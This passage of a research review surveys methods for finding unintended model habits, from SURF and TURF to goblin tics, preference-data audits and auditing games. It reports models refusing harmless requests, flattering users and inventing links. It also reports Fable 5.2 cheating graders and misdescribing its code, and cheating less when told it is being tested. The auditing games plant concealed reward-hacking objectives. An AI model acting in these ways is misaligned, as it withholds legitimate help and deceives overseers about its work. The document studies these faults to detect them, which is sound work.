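| Yes-or-no question | 90 + 60 = 150 | 42% | 90 + 60 + 80 = 230 | 50% |
| Arithmetic | 90 + 30 = 120 | 33% | 90 | 20% |
| History | 60 | 17% | 60 + 80 = 140 | 30% |
| Russian | 30 | 8% | 0 | 0% |

The search now concentrates on yes-or-no questions and has dropped Russian, even though Russian might have caused a failure in combination with other attributes. Each run therefore settles on its own small set of attributes, so the researchers typically started 15 runs in parallel to get more varied results. The weights also don't show which attribute causes a failure. History gained weight in the example because it appeared in a high-scoring prompt, but the yes-or-no format may have been the only cause.

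### Failures in the models of late 2025

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and on Tülu 3. For each of four kinds of failure, the table shows the share of a search's 75 final outputs that violated the rubric.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignored the user's other needs, such as distress | Contradicting a user who was right | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
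| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These percentages cover only the prompts that scored highest in a long search, so they do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. With 15 runs of 20 rounds and 360 prompts per round, SURF would try 108,000 prompts. A model could fail on fewer than one in a thousand of them and still show 100% in the table. Haiku's 100% means that SURF found 75 harmless requests that Haiku refused.

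A low figure is also weak evidence that a model is free of the fault. GPT-5.1 shows 0% for unneeded code, but the researchers report that in one case it turned a user's plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program. A fifth search, for needless mathematics, found few failures in any model. The researchers suggest that either the models handle mathematics more reliably or the search was worse at finding these failures. Claude Opus 4.5's low score for needless contradictions calls for some caution because the same model was the judge.

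To check whether the failures were systematic, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one slightly in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except for needless mathematics. Rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly. A user who types one of these prompts therefore has a good chance of seeing the failure, though few users may ever type one.

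The searches used single prompts with nothing before them. Commercial assistants usually also receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, the failure rates fell considerably but not to zero. These prompts describe how Claude should behave, which may explain the improvement.

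Extra text of any kind may also help. In a separate test, Tülu 3 denied true facts less often when example exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges showed an assistant denying claims. The researchers suggest that the model learned the habit from short, standalone questions, and that a longer context looks less like its training examples. They did not test conversations of several turns, where other failures may appear.

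### Tracing an answer to its source

SURF finds a failure but not its cause, so the researchers built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to trace the cause. TURF needs the model's training data, which Tülu 3's developers had published.

To prepare the data, TURF has a language model write ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response for every training example. Another model converts each attribute into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that attributes with similar meanings have similar numbers. TURF then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, with "informal tone" and "casual register" in the same group.

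When someone gives TURF a bad answer to explain, one judge describes the answer with ten attributes without seeing the rubric, because a judge shown the rubric tends to write that the model "didn't follow instructions", which does not help a search. A second judge reads the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the violation. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, then counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs in the same examples. The most frequent group that also describes the user's prompt is the suspected trigger.

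SURF had found that Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. Given "provides extensive code examples" as the attribute to explain, TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with 831 hits out of 1,000. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in Evol CodeAlpaca, which supplies only 11% of the prompts. Relative to its size, that dataset contains the word roughly 40 times as often as the rest of the data. When a user asked a similarly elaborate question about language, the model replied with code.

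A high hit count alone does not establish a trigger. The 831 hits show that training answers with a lot of code mostly followed formal requests, but a model could use formality as a cue only if formal requests also tended to lead to code. The count could have been just as high if other datasets had contained many formal requests with ordinary prose answers. The distribution of "elucidate" makes this less likely, at least for that word.

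Low counts can also be informative when the relevant dataset is tiny. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. TURF traced this to questions about a model's maker, with only 212 hits out of 1,000, but the researchers counted only 220 identity prompts in the whole collection. The original dataset has 24 different prompts, which the developers repeated ten times. In these examples, "Ai2" was always the right answer to a question about a model's maker, and nothing in them taught Tülu 3 to distinguish itself from other models.

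Some faults could be traced without TURF. Tülu 3 refused to answer harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples that declined to give technical details of that phone. Other faults came from bad data. One training prompt asked how to interest a child in reading, and the answer was a short story about a boy called Alex. Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction, and did so about 8% of the time on the examples the researchers tested.

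### What the cues cost in accuracy

Misplaced habits can also lower a model's score on tests of other skills. In NuminaMath-TIR, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in Tülu 3's other mathematics datasets, and 65% of the NuminaMath-TIR answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may invent the program's output.

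Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics collection without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented were often wrong. The model kept this habit through the final stage of training, even though that stage rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. If few of those problems contained LaTeX, the habit would have reduced the model's reward only slightly.

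A second test used the style of Tülu 3's data extraction tasks. These tasks begin with phrases such as "You will be shown", label their parts with words such as "Context:" and ask for a very short answer. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style but left out the request for a short answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and many were a single word with no reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 14%. The researchers also gave both versions of the questions to Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer with different training data. Its answer length and accuracy barely changed, so the new style had probably not made the questions harder in general.

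A benchmark score may therefore depend partly on whether the questions are laid out like those in one of the model's training datasets. Someone comparing Tülu 3 with Qwen2-7B on only one version of the logic questions could mistake the effect of layout for a difference in reasoning ability.

### Retraining with different examples

Retraining provides the strongest evidence that the data cause these habits. About 250 of the prompts in CoCoNot ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The training answers correctly deny that the person invented it. Tülu 3 then also denied real inventions, such as Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod, when a question had the same form.

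If all 250 questions in this form assume something false, a model can get every one right by denying the assumption. Adding 250 questions about true inventions makes that rule fail on half of the 500, so the model has to use what it knows about the invention. Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of false and true questions. These models denied true inventions less often when the training data had fewer false questions or more true ones.

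Neither remedy much weakened the behaviour that the 250 examples were meant to teach. In all the versions tested, the model still denied more than 90% of false inventions, so it apparently needed few of the examples to learn to do this.

Leaving out all of CoCoNot also lowered the general rate of denials. The other prompts in that dataset do not use the invention format, but they also train the model to push back. This suggests that several groups of examples can together produce a habit, in which case a search for a single faulty source would find only part of the cause.

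The clearest result came from a more trivial habit: Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples had this ending, and it followed 93% of the questions with parts numbered 1 and 2. When the researchers removed the phrase from the training data, the model never used it for such questions, so the habit did not come from pretraining. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the mix affected how often the model used it.

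### Later training stages and newer models

TURF searched only Tülu 3's supervised data, although the model also went through preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers followed three habits through those stages, including a tendency to give very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. The habits grew stronger in some cases and weaker in others but generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes. The retraining experiments did not include full reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much a corrected dataset would improve the finished model.

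Using a larger model did not solve the problem. The three versions of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were trained on the same supervised data, and all three learned the accidental patterns to a significant degree. The smallest learned them most consistently.

Finding habits that a model learns from preferences or rewards requires a different method. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to find what distinguishes the preferred answers in a dataset from the rejected ones before anyone trains a model on it. The analysis pointed to unwanted patterns in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. A model trained on Dolci became easier to trick into giving harmful answers than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

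Murray and colleagues ran all their causal tests on Tülu 3. They did not trace any commercial model's failure, including Haiku 4.5's arithmetic failure, to particular training examples. Their rubric for contradictions mentions a suspicion that training against hallucinations and conspiracy theories had gone too far. That would resemble the effect of CoCoNot, but it remains a guess.

A later Claude model provides better evidence that commercial training has the same problem. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and that this discovery led to changes in the training of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports fewer needless refusals and more honest accounts of the model's own work. Early users still complained that the model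 was too argumentative about facts and occasionally refused harmless requests. These complaints resemble the failures SURF found, though Anthropic does not link them to any dataset.

Reading a dataset before training may not be enough to prevent such surprises. Ye and colleagues used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They showed machine learning researchers 64 of these and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so people may do better on ordinary ones. But each of these datasets had only about 150 examples, whereas Tülu 3's developers would have had to check more than 900,000.

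## Odd habits found by comparing matched outputs

Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's habits because its developers had published the training data. With a commercial model, usually only the developer can do this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's search for why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to make one version of ChatGPT more playful. The main evidence came from matched outputs, which are answers to the same task that differ in the feature under study.

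### Goblins in ChatGPT

The first clear sign of the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Test scores and training measurements had not drawn attention to the habit. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

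Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which added standing instructions to their chats. The Nerdy instructions told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

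These counts show where the goblins appeared, but not why. Instructions to be playful could explain part of the difference, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. But the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was strengthening it.

### Comparing answers to the same task

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task and a reward signal scores them. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

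Comparing answers to the same task avoids the common mistake of crediting a word with a score difference that comes from the task. Suppose a reward gives every answer to a storytelling task 8 points and every answer to a tax question 4 points, whatever words they contain. The model writes ten answers to each, and goblins appear in eight of the stories and one of the tax answers. The nine answers with goblins average 7.6 points and the other eleven average 4.7, but within each task, answers with and without goblins score the same.

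Creature words went with higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets, but this figure does not measure how much higher the scores were. If creature words had not affected the reward, their scores would have been higher by chance in about half of the datasets.

The matched answers may also have differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would show whether the word itself raised the reward, but OpenAI does not report such a test. Either way, answers with creatures earned more reward, so training would have made them more common.

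### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions had tripled from 3% to 9%, the rate without them might have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%.

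OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is plausible because the same weights produce the answers in both conditions, so a change that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. But the two rates would also rise together if some other part of training favoured creatures everywhere. A stronger test, which OpenAI does not report, would compare two copies of the model, one trained with the Nerdy reward and one without. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they retrained Tülu 3 without the phrase "I hope it is correct".

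The company also proposes that the habit reinforced itself through training data written by its own models. The reward gives playful answers higher scores, and some of these answers mention a creature. As training continues, the model writes more such answers. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on these examples strengthens the habit and can spread it beyond the Nerdy personality.

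OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. How much these examples contributed to the habit is still a matter of inference.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. This model never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions, though it does not show whether the transfer or the reused examples contributed more.

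Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the mentions of creatures. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured such mentions and filtered out data containing creature words.

### Reading preference data before training

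OpenAI investigated the goblins only after people had noticed them. Bhalla and colleagues instead tried to predict a model's new habits from its preference data, before the model was trained on it. This data consists of matched outputs, since each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. They worked mainly with Dolci, which has about 260,000 of these pairs. Their company, Goodfire, is building the method into a commercial product called Silico, so it has a financial interest in the results.

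Their starting point is a standard result about training with a reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best possible model under these conditions gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and these earn 0.5 points more than answers that are otherwise just as good. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a goblin by e², or about 7.4, and the share of answers with goblins rises from 1% to about 7%. The same happens with anything else that the reward favours. In direct preference optimisation, the preferences play the part of the reward.

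To find what the preferences favour, Bhalla and colleagues ran the pairs through a model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. Single features were often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together and treated each group as a concept. They then used two methods to look for concepts that separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

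The first, the feature-conditioned view, starts from a concept in the answers. It sorts the pairs into topics according to the concepts that appear in either answer. For each pair, it computes u, the share of the concept's features that are active only in the chosen answer minus the share active only in the rejected one. It then compares each topic with the rest of the data:

Δ = (average u inside the topic) − (average u outside it)

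If u for praise averages 0.20 in pairs about physics and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is 0.15, which suggests that the data reward praise particularly in answers about physics. The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For instance, chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only results that pointed in the same direction in both halves.

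The second, the prompt-conditioned view, starts from a kind of prompt and looks for concepts that distinguish the chosen answers to it. It can show whether chosen refusals follow dangerous requests, as they should, or ordinary requests for advice, while a general count might show only that refusals are common among chosen answers. In both views, a language model describes each group from a sample of its contents, and people check the examples.

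### Accuracy of the predictions

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's preference pairs and compared its answers before and after. The feature-conditioned predictions matched the measured changes with an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned predictions. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

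The researchers tested the method on prompts from Dolci itself and measured the changes with the same kind of features they had used for the predictions. The R² of 0.9 therefore does not show how well the method predicts answers to unfamiliar prompts, or whether people have interpreted the concepts correctly. It also does not mean that the method predicts nine in ten new habits. To check particular habits, the researchers had to examine the model's behaviour directly.

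One group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics. The chosen answers tended to have more links, and the model learned to add more links, which made its answers look well sourced. The researchers inspected the model's links by hand and found that almost all were invented.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that after training, the model also praised users who sent nonsensical or falsely profound questions about physics, which it had previously answered neutrally. Standard tests showed little change in how sycophantic the model was overall.

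The strangest group contained requests for stories in which characters pass gas while relaxing in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers were vividly detailed stories, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Probably no one would have thought to test for this in advance.

The method also helped explain why training on Dolci had weakened the model's safeguards. In many of the relevant pairs, a user presented a harmful request as fiction and the chosen answer complied. One prompt asked the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in an imaginary world.

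### A test with planted goblins

None of these habits had a known source to check the method against, so Bhalla and colleagues also planted some. In a reference to the goblin problem, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in Dolci's supervised data to mention goblins. In the preference data, they generated new pairs for another 5% of prompts, with goblins only in the chosen answer. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of unrelated benchmark questions.

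They then repeated the preference training with four different remedies:

- Token filtering removes the words that express the habit from the training signal.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward. The new reward is r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the habit and λ sets the size of the penalty.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model can attribute the goblins to the request. The researchers leave the request out when they test the model.
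- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards goblins during training, so its weights have less need to change in that direction.

All four greatly reduced the mentions of goblins. Token filtering worked less well on other planted traits, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which depend on the whole answer rather than a few words. The creature words that OpenAI filtered were easier to target.

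Inoculation prompting somewhat resembles how OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality, with instructions that asked for playful language. Mentions of goblins and other creatures still spread to other chats, and the reason may have been that a request for playfulness was too general to account for goblins in particular.

The experiment with planted goblins is better evidence for the remedies than for the search, because the researchers knew what they had planted and built their measure of it from separate examples with and without the trait. Goodfire reports that its method also identified the goblins in the data, but a harder test would be to give the data to people who did not know what to look for.

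### Habits that the remedies did not remove

The natural habits were more stubborn. For four of them, Bhalla and colleagues compared ordinary preference training with the best remedy they had found.

| Habit | Measure | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented links | Number of links in answers on sensitive topics | Significant reduction, but not to the level before preference training |
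| Flattery about physics | Rating by a language model | No statistically significant reduction |
| The fan fiction | Rating by a language model | No statistically significant reduction |
| Recognising benchmark questions | How often the model named the source | No statistically significant reduction |

In the fan fiction case, the researchers filtered out the preference pairs that matched certain patterns, but preference training still strengthened the habit somewhat. They later found a much larger set of similar examples in OLMo's supervised data. The model had probably learned the habit from those examples, and other preference pairs that rewarded related behaviour may then have reinforced it. GPT-5.5 had a similar problem, because retiring the Nerdy personality did not remove the mentions of creatures already in its supervised data.

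The difficulty with the flattery was that, apart from the physics group, the researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data. The model was also already quite sycophantic before it trained on that data. A stronger penalty on sycophancy only brought the model back to about that earlier level, and a very strong one lowered its benchmark accuracy without reducing sycophancy further.

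A fix can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. In another experiment, the researchers tried to suppress one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. They counted these with simple text searches, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion. Suppressing one habit usually suppressed the others too, probably because most of the tools had captured a general tendency towards heavy formatting. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less formatting overall.

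The remedies worked better on the weakened safeguards, for which Dolci had many relevant examples. Reward shaping was the most consistent method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It made them refuse more harmful requests and kept much of the benchmark accuracy they had gained from preference training.

### Matched runs of Claude Fable 5.2

Researchers without access to a model's training can still compare its behaviour under two conditions that differ in one detail. Goodhart Labs, which is developing a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, did this with Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. According to peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but almost never in most of the test environments. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as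 often.

To see whether this honesty depended on being tested, peralice took an environment with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative. The test covered only one environment, chosen because the same change had been especially informative there in earlier work.

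Some of the remaining cheating was easy to miss. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used slightly different numbers from the descriptions, and that the differences affected what the solutions did.

As a control, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from an existing programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws, and raised the target score so that the model could not reach it easily. The model cheated here too, by doing an unusual amount of work outside the function being measured and tailoring its solution to the test data. Overall, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, even though it cheated far less often on the Goodhart Labs benchmark.

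## How well inspection works when it is tested

Most of the inspections described so far found a fault, but that doesn't show how often inspection misses one. To measure that, researchers need models with known faults. Bhalla and colleagues had planted their goblins themselves, so they knew what to look for. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

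### From human teams to automated investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward to score highly. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, because a model that admits its fault when asked is too easy to audit. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

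One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate or to show which methods work best. The result may also depend on the kind of fault. In a game that Taylor and colleagues ran later in 2025, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Human teams can't repeat an audit, since they know the answer once the game is over. An AI agent can start every attempt afresh, so Bricken and colleagues had agents investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' game.

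AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, but others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example chats in which an assistant behaved that way, and the other half from documents about fictional tests in which the model had done so. Many of the models then readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some only on examples of answers that revealed nothing, and for others they also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore exists in four versions, one for each combination of these training methods.

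The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
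| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Imitated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prescribed opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. The helper model writes many varied openings, and the investigator receives all the continuations. This tool and the next two in the table inspect only the model's outputs.

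The tool's 58.0% success rate is an average over models that vary greatly in how hard they are to inspect. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs when training had not penalised confessions and in 82.6% when it had. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from example chats. The difference is probably because the tool has models continue a text, which suits those that learned their behaviour from texts.

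The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect also depended on how the researchers trained the models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | 6.7 points better than chat alone |
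| Example chats | Examples only | About the same |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | 3.5 points worse |
| Example chats | Confessions penalised | 3.8 points worse |

On the hardest group, which combined example chats with penalised confessions, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Someone who tested the tools only on the first group would have concluded that they help. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with a fault that arose by accident.

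### Why useful evidence went unused

Internal tools sometimes gave the investigator a useful clue. One model had a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared when it discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with the best output-based tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the same version.

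In other cases, the investigator had a good clue but didn't follow it up. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers expected by the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Investigators can check a suspicion fairly easily once they have thought of it.

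Investigators also often left their tools unused. In two thirds of the runs where they had text continuation but no helper model, they never tried text continuation. The helper improved results largely because it did the text continuation for them.

A tool can also mislead an investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, which the investigator then pursued. The transcripts from Petri mostly came from scenarios with opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators who read summaries of these transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions as those who only had chat, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

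Part of the problem may be that the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a relatively small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. The planted behaviours may make the benchmark too easy in one respect, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

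### Testing a suspicion by retraining

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used training itself as a test. They train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share p of the weights in an adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the model. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it openly. Their measure compares this with training the whole adapter:

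R = (behaviour score after training a share p) / (behaviour score after training all of it)

The researchers planted five behaviours that appeared only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish the five models from versions without the behaviours, but brief training with p at 5% distinguished all five.

The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search with a very large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

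Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, after selecting models that clearly displayed their planted behaviour. The training examples only had to be related to that behaviour. But an auditor must still have some suspicion of what the behaviour is to choose the examples, and many AuditBench runs failed at that step. The researchers did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

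### Faults that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested inspection on faults that arose naturally. Its program, CHIVE, starts with tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model flags unexpected behaviour, then makes 5 to 15 counterfactual edits to the prompt to find the cause. A separate judge reviews the evidence. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

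One prompt was a request for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two parameters, "max" and "min". It picks a random number from 0 up to but not including "max", rounds it down and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range.

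When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma was relying on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic. This shortcut usually works, because most parameters called "max" do set the maximum.

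CHIVE found this cause by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether internal tools could help someone predict the effect of an edit without making it. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about an edit, and had it estimate the probability that the claim was true. One claim was that renaming the parameters would change how often Gemma misstated the range. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming the parameters cut the rate from 87% to 3%, so that claim was true.

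In some trials, Opus saw only the conversation. In others, it could also make up to five requests to one of three internal tools:

- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the most active features at chosen points in the text, with a description of each
- an activation oracle, which answered questions about the activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which described an activation in ordinary prose.

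None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the instructions and settings for each tool, but the predictions still didn't improve. Several of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

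The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled Opus or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. The main problem was that they described the parts of an explanation without connecting them. In the randomNum example, a tool's output might show that the activations contained information about parameter names and a numerical range, but Opus would still have to guess whether the names caused the wrong range. Among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

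This also helps explain why the same kinds of tool had worked in some auditing games. A planted fault can appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may show up although nobody has mentioned it. An investigator can look for anything that seems out of place. But with a natural fault such as Gemma's, the cause is in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out when it appears in the activations.

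### What the CHIVE test excludes

The negative result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor edit the prompt, because doing so would have meant running the experiment whose result it had to predict. They also excluded changes to the activations, such as steering and activation patching, because these come close to running that experiment. But such changes provided much of the strongest internal evidence in earlier cases, including the maze network's cheese channels. The test also left out circuit analysis, which might recover causal links that a description of activations misses.

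The best achievable score on the test is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict from activations. So the researchers could only compare each tool's score with the score from the conversation text alone.

Anyone who can edit the prompt can see the effect directly, so they have no practical need for a tool that predicts it. Karvonen and colleagues justify the test as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Developers already use internal tools to investigate that question, which no simple edit to the prompt can settle. If a tool fails on this test, where the answer is known, developers have reason to trust it less on questions where nobody can check its answers.

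One defence of internal tools is that they need not be right every time, because people can test the hypotheses they suggest. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested such a hypothesis. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training prompts had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time, but these cases don't show that it found anything an investigator would otherwise have missed.

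Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes equally well, so the improvement is not evidence that a model can inspect its own workings better than another model can.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

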